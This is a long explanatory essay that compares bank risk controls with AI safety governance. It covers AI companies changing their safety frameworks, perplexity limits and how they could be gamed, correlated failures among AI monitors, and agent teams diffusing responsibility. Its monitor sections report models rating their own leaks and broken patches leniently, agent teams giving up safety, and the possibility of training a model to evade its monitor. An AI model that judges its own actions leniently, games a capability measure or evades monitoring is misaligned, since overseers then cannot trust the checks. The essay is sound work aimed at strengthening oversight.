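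Hagan also ran the model himself, typing data into spreadsheets for hours each day. The reviewers had noticed that this process was "error prone" but approved the model on condition that the office automate it. The office never did, and nobody checked whether it had. One calculation error probably halved the model's estimate of how much prices moved, which lowered the VaR. The bank withdrew the model on 10 May and went back to the old one.

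The office had limits or advisory levels for five risk measures, including VaR, and the traders exceeded all five. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches between January and the end of April. A separate measure used for capital rules, which estimates losses over a very bad year, projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion in late February. Peter Weiland, a senior risk manager at the office, wrote that the figures looked like "garbage", and later explained that he meant they were unreliable. The projection was close to the actual loss partly by luck, but it was still a warning, and it came from a model that the traders had not managed to replace. Weiland told investigators that his job was to describe risks and that the head of the office was responsible for enforcing the limits.

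### Prices chosen by the traders

The traders also influenced how their existing losses were measured. Dealers quote two prices for a credit derivative, a lower one at which they will buy and a higher one at which they will sell. The office had usually valued its contracts near the midpoint. From late January, as losses grew, the traders began to use whichever end of the range made the losses look smaller. Small price differences matter on a portfolio this big, since one tenth of a percentage point on $50 billion is $50 million. In mid-March a junior trader kept a spreadsheet comparing the two methods. Reported losses for the year were $161 million, and midpoint prices would have made them $593 million.

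The office had a Valuation Control Group whose job was to test the traders' prices. The group later calculated that the gap had reached $512 million at the end of March. In May, the bank's controller reviewed the valuations, changed a few prices that fell outside the dealers' range and accepted the rest as consistent with industry practice. Testing each price separately in this way can pass a hundred individually defensible prices even if all of them favour the traders.

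In an order of September 2013, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the control group was understaffed and poorly supervised, and that its price tests were subjective enough for the traders to influence. JPMorgan admitted the facts in the order and paid the SEC $200 million.

The problem came to light partly because other people had money at stake. JPMorgan's investment bank held some of the same derivatives and valued them differently. Firms on the other side of the office's trades noticed the difference and disputed how much collateral each side owed. The disputed amounts peaked at $690 million. In May the bank's deputy chief risk officer ordered the office to price its positions as the investment bank did, using midpoints from an independent pricing service. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, this ended both the disputes and the false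 valuations. In July the bank added $660 million to the losses it had reported for the first quarter.

Another department already used this remedy, which was cheap, so the bank could have used it from the start. It worked because it took the choice of price away from the traders. Adding staff to the control group would have helped less, because they would still have had to argue with traders who knew the market better. But independent prices exist only for things that other people trade. VaR has no outside source, because nobody can observe the loss a portfolio might suffer next month.

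### Silicon Valley Bank's deposits

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review describes a change to the bank's model of interest-rate risk that made the risk look smaller.

The model depended on an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank. When rates rise, a bank loses on its bonds but gains on the deposits that stay, because it keeps paying little for them while other funding becomes more expensive. A hypothetical bank with $100 billion of bonds and $90 billion of deposits might lose $10 billion on the bonds when rates rise by two percentage points. If the bank assumes that deposits stay for two years, it counts a gain of 2% a year on $90 billion, or $3.6 billion in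 total, and its net loss is $6.4 billion. If it assumes four years, the gain is $7.2 billion and the net loss is $2.8 billion.

Silicon Valley Bank was breaching its limit on this kind of loss when it lengthened the assumed life of its deposits in April 2022. The change lowered the measured risk without removing any risk from the balance sheet. The bank had a consultant's study and some analysis of its own to support the change, but the Federal Reserve thought this evidence was poor because the deposits were recent, the customers were unusual, and rising rates tend to make people move their money sooner.

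This case is harder to police than JPMorgan's because it can involve only a judgement about the future that happened to suit the bank, without any spreadsheet error or false price. Few people would have objected to a well-supported study that changed the same assumption. A useful check is whether the bank would have adopted the study's result as quickly if it had made the breach worse.

### Trying again until the loan passes

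Employees who can't change a model can still change its inputs. Berg's mortgage study found loan officers adjusting applicants' details to avoid a risk manager. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, a 2013 working paper by Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl, examines this behaviour more closely, using about 240,000 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank. The bank made its decisions by applying a fixed cut-off to a computer score based on facts such as income and existing debts. Loan officers earned more if they lent more, and they could enter an application several times.

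Officers made more attempts when the first score fell just short of the cut-off. When the bank moved the cut-off, the extra attempts appeared just short of the new one. Loans that took more attempts also defaulted more often, which points to manipulation. If officers had been trying again for innocent reasons, such as finding a payslip the customer had forgotten, the later scores should have been more accurate, and loans that needed many attempts should have been no riskier than their final scores indicated.

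The same thing can happen in a test of an AI model, even if nobody enters a false figure. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of scoring below a danger threshold each time a team runs a noisy test. If the team runs it three times, the chance that at least one score falls below the threshold is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Each rerun may have a sensible justification, such as a fault in the previous set-up. A reviewer who sees only the last score can't tell whether the reruns were justified, so the developer should log every run and give the reviewer the full log.

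### Effective challenge in the US guidance

American regulators had already described the kind of review that JPMorgan's new model needed. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risk of relying on faulty models. It defined effective challenge as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

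According to SR 11-7, reviewers have better incentives if they are separate from the people who develop the model, and if their pay and the firm's culture reward criticism. They need enough technical skill to understand the model. Their influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. JPMorgan's reviewers were competent enough to see that the spreadsheets were a weakness, and they could have withheld approval. They approved the model anyway, under pressure from the traders and while senior risk officers were describing it as the remedy for a breach. The guidance was already nine months old, so a sound definition of good review was clearly not enough.

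On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) also issued. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and lets them fit their controls to the models they use. According to regalert.today's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance still emphasises "effective independent challenge", among other things.

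The new version is less strict with banks, at least formally. The FDIC stated that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). SR 11-7 was not binding either, but examiners used it to criticise banks, and reviewers inside a bank could point to that when a business unit wanted quick approval.

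Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains that the guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies plan a separate request for information on the risks of AI models, according to Leung's *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* (2026). An AI developer who wants a banking standard for reviewing language models will therefore have to adapt the old one.

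### Tests and thresholds at AI companies

An AI company usually chooses for itself which danger to test for, which test and threshold to use, and when to make the next revision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers specify in advance which dangerous capabilities their safety frameworks cover and decide how test results affect release. It's hard to see who else could have started this work, since developers know their models best and there is no outside standard for most of these dangers. But JPMorgan's traders also knew their derivatives best, so expertise doesn't by itself justify letting developers control the measure of risk.

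A threshold set in advance restrains a company only if tests can show whether a model has crossed it, and that has become harder to show. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that companies justify releases partly by showing that a model's abilities, and so its risks, lie below some upper bound. Failing a hard test provides such a bound, but once a model passes every test the company has, the results no longer show how much more it could do.

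Early in 2026, METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate's margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, partly because the model had solved some of METR's hardest problems. A company with a 20-hour threshold could have used this result to justify deciding either that the model had crossed it or that it had not. When a measurement is that imprecise, the decision depends on the judgement of whoever interprets it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had chosen the right level of safeguards for the model but that its process for choosing "is breaking down".

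Outside reviewers can examine this judgement, but they often rely on the company's own measurements. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions and shared a draft of an internal review. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's own test suites and its internal monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR did scrutinise the reasoning, but JPMorgan's independent pricing service went further because it supplied the figure itself.

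### Changes to safety frameworks in 2025 and 2026

A developer can also change the framework. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework and stopped tracking persuasion as a possible source of catastrophe, saying it would handle persuasion through its rules on how models behave and how customers may use them. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities in its own framework. Both decisions are defensible, but as a result a model's ability to manipulate people can count towards a release threshold at Google DeepMind and not at OpenAI.

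The OpenAI revision also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The public announcement is the most useful condition, because OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the other two.

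In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft of a model by sophisticated insiders. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. The change may well have been reasonable, since it is very hard to protect a model from skilled employees who need access to it. But the timing was bad, because outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had corrected an unrealistic rule or had found that it would miss its own deadline.

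A much larger change followed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if safeguards fell behind. The third version of its framework instead committed the company to publishing plans and regular risk reports. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors went ahead.

OpenAI's clause about rivals rests on the same argument. Credit Suisse similarly cut Archegos's margin because another bank charged less. The argument is stronger for AI than for the bank, because the public gains little if the most careful developer stops and a careless one takes its place. But the argument applies to almost any burdensome safeguard, and the company that wants to drop the safeguard decides when it applies.

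Developers can't freeze their frameworks, because the field is young and a threshold from 2023 may measure the wrong thing. JPMorgan's normal practice suggests a compromise. The company could change a test or threshold at any time, but it would judge any model already in testing by both the old version and the new one. If the results disagreed, the board would see both and decide. The company could explain any real fault in the old rule to the directors, and the rest of the revision could go ahead without waiting for them.

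### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026). No company would define this measure alone. It applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text before any reinforcement learning.

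A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

*loss* = the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens

*perplexity* = e raised to the power of the loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. If the probability is one half, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2. Lower figures mean better prediction. Researchers often call the loss "log-perplexity".

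Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on superintelligence, with safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

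A clear advantage of the proposal over most safety frameworks is that a single number, fixed in advance, leaves a company less room to decide afterwards which results matter. OpenAI also published its own scores, although it expected this to help competitors. The scores come from 13 models and a fixed set of data from the company's own code (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Models are less likely to have seen private data in training, but outsiders can't use it to repeat the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the set is small (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

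The figures are also hard to compare between companies, because each divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the correct next word a probability of one quarter. One treats the word as a single token and has a loss of 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of one half, and has a loss of 0.69 per token. The predictions are equally good, but the second model looks far more advanced. According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic first. Pachocki had named comparing companies as one of the difficulties.

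Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out. Loss doesn't capture progress from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

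Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. With almost no effort, a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. JPMorgan's traders wanted a lower figure, while an AI company would want a higher one, but either change makes the risk look smaller without reducing it. His third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. Anthropic has some evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents.

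Kaplan's company, Anthropic, has an interest in opposing a simple limit because it would be the first company stopped. But people with no model to sell share his concern about gaming. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text. That trick would be obvious, so they worry more about subtle ones, and about honest changes of method, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, that nobody could confidently call cheating.

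His first objection also has some independent support. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models that anyone can download. Among those with equally good pretraining, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best such models overall. Ivanov doubts he can assume the same of the leading companies, but if it holds for them, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, which would still be a large effect for one rule.

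Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover more of the danger, but someone must choose the tests and combine the scores, which restores some of the discretion that a single number removes. A company could also game the evasion measure, for example by training a model against the monitor that tests it.

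Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity, despite its faults, if a reasonable third party judges whether companies have kept to it. Pachocki's proposal doesn't name such a party. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared set of test data, which would solve much of the problem of comparison. Detecting manipulation would be harder, because auditors would have to read each company's training methods and data, and perhaps train its models further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

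## AI monitors built from the model they watch

Suppose a bank asks a compliance officer to help design a savings account, and a year later she has to judge whether its terms are fair. If she finds a fault, it may be her own, so she has a reason to play it down. She may also miss it, because people tend to overlook the same thing twice. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards warned that work on product development can make it harder for compliance staff to do their control job later. It told banks to handle such work carefully but did not tell them to ban it. That seems right, since an officer who sees a product early can stop a bad idea before the bank sells the product.

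An AI company faces a similar choice when it uses one of its own models to monitor another, or has a model check its own work. The company trained the monitor and the model it watches on similar data with similar methods. The monitor has no reputation to protect, but it may miss the same problems as that model, and some experiments have found that models judge their own actions leniently.

### The arithmetic of two checks

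A second check is useful only for what the first one misses. Let *p* be the chance that the first check misses a harmful action, *q* the chance that the second does, and *r* the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0, a miss by one check says nothing about the other. The chance that both miss is

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

The first term is the answer for independent checks. The second adds the overlap, which is *r* multiplied by the standard deviation of each check's misses. If each check misses 10% of harmful actions, the square root comes to 0.09, which gives these results:

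| Correlation *r* | Both checks miss | Of 100 actions the first check misses, the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

A company that tested each check separately would find a 90% success rate in every row of the table, so it could believe that only 1% of harmful actions get through when the true figure is 5.5%.

The watched model may itself be the first check, since it ought to recognise a harmful action and not take it. If it misjudges the action, a monitor that is a copy of it may do so for the same reason.

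A weaker monitor can therefore be the better second check if its misses overlap less with the first check's, provided it isn't too much weaker. Suppose the first check misses 10% of harmful actions. The company can add a monitor from the same family that misses only 5%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two checks' misses, or another company's model that misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.1. Both checks would miss 3.8% of harmful actions with the same-family monitor and 3.2% with the other company's model. But if the other company's model missed 30%, the 3.2% would rise to 4.4%, and the same-family monitor would be better.

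Even unrelated monitors will tend to miss harmful actions that are hard for anyone to recognise, so a high correlation between two monitors' misses doesn't prove that shared training is to blame. To find out how much shared training contributes, researchers have to compare pairs of models from the same company with pairs from different companies.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that language models often give the same wrong answer. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. In another comparison, of 349 models on 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for guessing.

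Models from the same company agreed on their mistakes more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points in the larger comparison and 2 in the smaller one, after allowing for accuracy. A shared base architecture added nearly 8 points in the larger comparison. In the smaller one, accuracy mattered more than whether the models came from the same company. A pair agreed on their mistakes about 5 points more often when one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher. So an AI company that uses a rival's model as its monitor probably gains some independence, but it may gain less as both models improve.

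Choosing a model from a different maker also doesn't guarantee different errors. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both have failed, so none of them can be used directly as *r* in the formula. A monitor that either raises an alarm or stays silent can miss in only one way, so *r* has to be based on how often both monitors fail on the same action.

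Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure closer to *r*. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

*similarity* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 49% of the questions and will choose the same wrong option on another 3%, so chance agreement is 52%. If they give the same answer on 76% of the questions, their agreement beyond chance is 0.24 out of a possible 0.48, for a similarity of 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. For yes-or-no decisions by two equally accurate models, the similarity equals *r*.

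Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this. The trend is worrying because people are likely to depend more on AI checkers as models' mistakes become harder for humans to find. However, all 130 models date from early 2025 or before, and the trend may not hold for much stronger ones.

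More recent work has also found little variety among models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models from 20 providers differed only within a narrow range, and that those differences had a modest link to how often models failed together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

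Yet at least one of those models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. The vote missed some of these answers because voting doesn't identify which model is right. A company with several monitors can do better by having a person examine any action that even one of them flags. This catches more than a vote would, but it also produces more false alarms. Two monitors that each raise a false alarm on one harmless action in a thousand could together produce nearly twice as many false alarms as one.

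### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues also tested whether models give better marks to models like themselves. They asked 39 models 8,707 hard questions from 14 subjects, once as multiple choice and once with a written answer required. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its mistakes were to those of other models. Nine models then judged the written answers right or wrong without an answer key.

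All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because capable models resemble each other partly by getting the same questions right. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. One large judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a large Llama model from Meta, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

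This is still a correlation. To show that similarity causes the higher marks, researchers would have to make a model less like the judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call a challenging open problem.

Shared mistakes could produce the pattern without any favouritism. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge without an answer key relies on the answer it would have given itself. It marks a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one, and it marks down a correct answer to a question it would get wrong. In their tests, judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underrated stronger ones. In a monitor, overrating would let bad work through and underrating would cause false alarms.

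Other tests have found no strong favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how safely models respond on matters affecting children, used three leading models as judges and also tested them. The judges showed no strong tendency to report fewer failures by their own families. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared a Qwen judge with one from another company, DeepSeek, on text written by a smaller Qwen model. On one task the Qwen judge scored 0.840 and the DeepSeek judge 0.857, so the Qwen judge showed no advantage on its own family's text.

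An AI judge that gives higher marks to answers from its own model family is not necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier research on this problem, including a study that adjusted for quality and still found a preference for the judge's own family. The bias probably depends on the task and the judge, so a developer would have to test for it on the kind of action its monitor will check.

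### A model that reviews what it has just done

The evidence of bias is stronger when a model rates its own action in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, keeping the action the same and changing where it appeared. In one version, the action appeared in a new conversation as material from the user. In the others, the model rated the action in the same answer that produced it, or one turn later.

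One experiment had a model rate patches, which are small program changes meant to fix a fault. The researchers ran each program's own tests to find out which patches worked. For a random pair of one working and one broken patch, the model gave the working one the higher score about 99% of the time when it rated patches in new conversations, but only about 89% of the time when it rated each patch in the same answer that had produced it. Ratings rose most for broken patches, which are the ones a checker most needs to catch.

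In another test, models became five times as likely to approve insecure code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had apparently just leaked them itself. Some ratings became more cautious instead, but this happened five to ten times less often.

The bias came mainly from the action's place in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. When the code appeared in a new conversation, average ratings usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whoever the prompt named as the author. Letting the model reason for longer didn't reliably reduce the bias.

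This makes the problem fairly easy to avoid. The company can copy the action and the record of what led to it into a new conversation and have the model rate it there, much as a bank gives a loan file to an officer who was not at the meeting with the borrower. But asking in the same conversation is simpler and cheaper, because the computer has already processed the earlier text. This gives a product team with a tight budget a reason to choose the weaker check.

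The company's own tests may also not reveal the weakness. When a model rated patches written by another model, its ratings were about 99% reliable, even when the conversation made the patches look like its own work. A developer that tested its monitor only on a stored set of such patches would expect 99% reliability but get about 89% in use. The experiments used short, simple tasks, and Khullar and colleagues don't know how large the effect would be in long tasks done by AI agents.

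A new conversation deals with leniency towards an earlier decision. It does nothing about gaps in knowledge, which the model brings to every conversation.

### Teams in which every agent leaves the check to another

The Commission also worried that if compliance and the business share responsibility for a risk, the front line may stop treating it as its own. Critics of the three lines model say much the same about having several groups of checkers, and a recent experiment found a similar problem in teams of AI agents.

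Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. All ten agents ran on the same Claude model. The job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average.

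Nobody could meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500. In the final test, 28 of the 100 patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, so the average cost was at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's detection rate for sepsis cases was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less with the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't use the model's ability or tests of a single agent to predict how a team will behave.

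On the sepsis task, the main cause seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tended to work only on their own part of the program. They were less likely than single agents to run the finished software on real data, so they found fewer of its failures, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points. The same behaviour explained much less of the gap on the news task.

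Several obvious remedies failed on the sepsis task. The researchers had the programmers review one another's work, gave each one its own reviewer, or had the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close it either, which casts some doubt on the common advice that risk is everyone's job. A rule that programmers must escalate safety concerns to the manager also failed to close the gap, since such a rule is little use if nobody has run the test that would reveal the problem.

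The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out what safety required and to name one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. The lead usually restored the habit of testing and fixing, while the document seems to have made the agents more cautious in general.

The safety lead had influence, which is one requirement of effective challenge, but it wasn't separate from the team building the product. It was one of the eight programmers, so in a bank it would belong to the first line. The result supports giving one agent a clear duty and the power to carry it out, but it provides little evidence on whether that agent should also be independent. In a further test, on writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command also helped, but the researchers didn't compare it with a lead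 inside the chain.

The study itself relies partly on a checker from the same family as the agents. All the agents were Claude models, and a Claude model read their records to decide who had tested or fixed what. It also graded the consulting proposals. The sepsis scores came from patient data, so the gap on that task doesn't depend on a Claude judge, but the explanation for the gap partly does. Agents from other model families may behave differently.

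### The case for using the company's own model

The safety lead ran on the same model as the rest of its team and still made the software safer. A checker from the same model family can be enough when harm gets through because nobody looked for it.

A developer has good reasons to build a monitor from the model it watches. That model may be the only one capable enough to follow the developer's most advanced system. The developer can also train the monitor on past incidents and connect it to internal records that another company's product couldn't read. A monitor sees unreleased research and customers' private data, which few companies would send to a competitor. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) compared 24 monitors and found that skill mattered and that combining monitors of different origins brought no detectable gain.

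These arguments are strongest when a company can run only one monitor. If it can run two, it could use its own model as the first and a publicly downloadable model from another family as the second. It would run the second on its own computers, so no secrets would leave the company. The outside model might be weaker, but as the arithmetic shows, a weaker monitor can still be the better second check if its mistakes are different enough. Training the watched model against either kind of monitor's verdicts can make those verdicts less informative.

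A developer can measure how much two monitors' misses overlap, rather than guess from who made them, by running both on, for example, 1,000 actions it already knows to be harmful. If each monitor misses 100 and both miss the same 40, then *r* is (0.04 − 0.01) divided by 0.09, or about 0.33. If their misses were independent, about 10 harmful actions would get past both monitors, so 40 is four times the expected number. The developer could then replace the second monitor with one from another model family and count the shared misses again.

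The test should include actions by the model that the company will monitor, since Khullar and colleagues found that testing a monitor on other models' work can make it look better than it is. The test also needs many harmful actions. With only 100, two monitors that each miss 10% would both miss about one if their misses were independent and about three if *r* were 0.2. Chance alone could easily produce that difference.

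## Pay, careers and budgets of the checkers

Bank risk officers and the people who set an automated monitor's threshold and read its alarms are paid by the company they check. They may lose part of a bonus or a promotion if they object to a profitable deal, but may lose nothing for years if they let it through. They also depend on the company for staff, software and computing power.

### The checker's own costs

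Suppose a risk officer thinks only of his own interests. He will block a loan when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *B*

Here *q* is the chance that the loan goes bad, *d* is the chance that someone then blames him while he still has something to lose, and *L* is how much the blame would hurt him. *B* is how much blocking the loan today would hurt him. Most people are less selfish than this, but the inequality shows which way pay and career prospects push them.

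Suppose, using invented figures, that a risk officer thinks a loan has a 10% chance of going bad. If it does, he sees a 40% chance of being blamed, which would cost him £50,000 in lost pay and promotion. Approving the loan therefore has an expected cost to him of £2,000. Blocking it means a week of arguments with the lenders, which he would pay £1,000 to avoid, so he blocks it. Now suppose the bank links his bonus to the lending division's profit, and blocking the loan would cut the bonus by £1,500. Blocking now costs him £2,500, so he approves the loan, although his opinion of it hasn't changed.

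This calculation does not include the bank's own loss. The officer stands to lose the same £50,000 whether the loan is for £1 million or £1 billion, unless a bigger failure brings more blame.

Bonuses tied to the lenders' profit and promotions that depend on the lenders' goodwill both raise *B*. A deferred bonus raises *d*, because the officer still has money at stake if the loan fails in its fourth year. Shares in the bank affect both sides, since they can lose value when the bank forgoes profit or suffers a loss, but one loan barely moves a large bank's share price. Reputation can also work either way. A record of sound objections may help an officer who hopes to work for a regulator, but an officer who approved a borrower last year has to admit a mistake to refuse the same borrower now.

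During a boom, *q* looks small and *B* grows. In *Lessons from the Financial Crisis for Risk Management*, written for the US inquiry into the crisis, Kashyap (2010) argues that risk managers are weakest after a run of good luck, when the danger is greatest. They then have to impose rough, subjective limits on the traders who seem to be the bank's most profitable employees. He cites press reports that the investment bank Merrill Lynch ignored a senior risk manager's objections and lowered the status of his job. In mid-2006 the bank also dismissed a bond manager who had informally capped its holdings of repackaged mortgage debt at $3 billion to $4 billion. The holdings soon grew by more than that every quarter.

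Pay can affect what people believe as well as what they do. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a company that moved some loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume they lent. Loans became 15% larger and the default rate rose by 28%, but these results don't show whether the officers believed the loans were sound or approved them despite doubts. Cole, Kanz and Klapper had experienced loan officers assess the same loans under different pay schemes, and the officers rated the loans as significantly less risky under the more permissive schemes. A bonus can therefore lower an officer's estimate of *q*, so he may approve a bad loan without feeling any conflict.

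### Paying control staff separately from the business

After the financial crisis, regulators tried to stop checkers' pay from depending on the profits of the lenders they checked. The Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), agreed by an international group of financial authorities, says that firms must pay risk and financial control staff independently of the business areas they oversee. HBOS, by contrast, had tied its divisional risk staff's pay to their divisions' results.

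The Financial Stability Forum gave a further reason for the rule: control staff supply the risk and profit figures that determine traders' bonuses. If the same short-term figures also determine control staff's pay, everyone who could correct an inflated profit figure gains from leaving it alone. The principles also require that control staff's pay be "commensurate with their key role in the firm". If a bank pays them too little, it may not attract good enough people, and those it hires may have less authority.

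The Forum's successor, the Financial Stability Board, added detailed standards in September 2009, under which firms hold back part of a bonus and cancel some of it if the business later loses money. The standards mainly affect risk-takers, but they also help the checkers, because a trader whose bonus depends on results four years away has less reason to fight a risk officer. The EU put the rule for control staff into law. Its 2013 Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to pay these staff for meeting the objectives of their own function, regardless of how the business they check performs.

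If a bank rewards risk officers for the number of loans they refuse, they will refuse good ones, and if it rewards them for quick decisions, they will approve loans without checking them properly. A flat salary, which the risk managers in Berg's mortgage study received, avoids both problems. However, Kupiec (2013) argues in *Incentive Compensation for Risk Managers when Effort is Unobservable* that a bank can't easily see how hard a risk manager works, so some incentive pay may be needed to get careful work. His argument comes from a theoretical model, but flat pay does have this weakness, since an officer who gains nothing from careful work may copy the lender's valuation to save time. A bank could respond by basing part of the officer's pay on internal audit's quality checks of a sample of past decisions.

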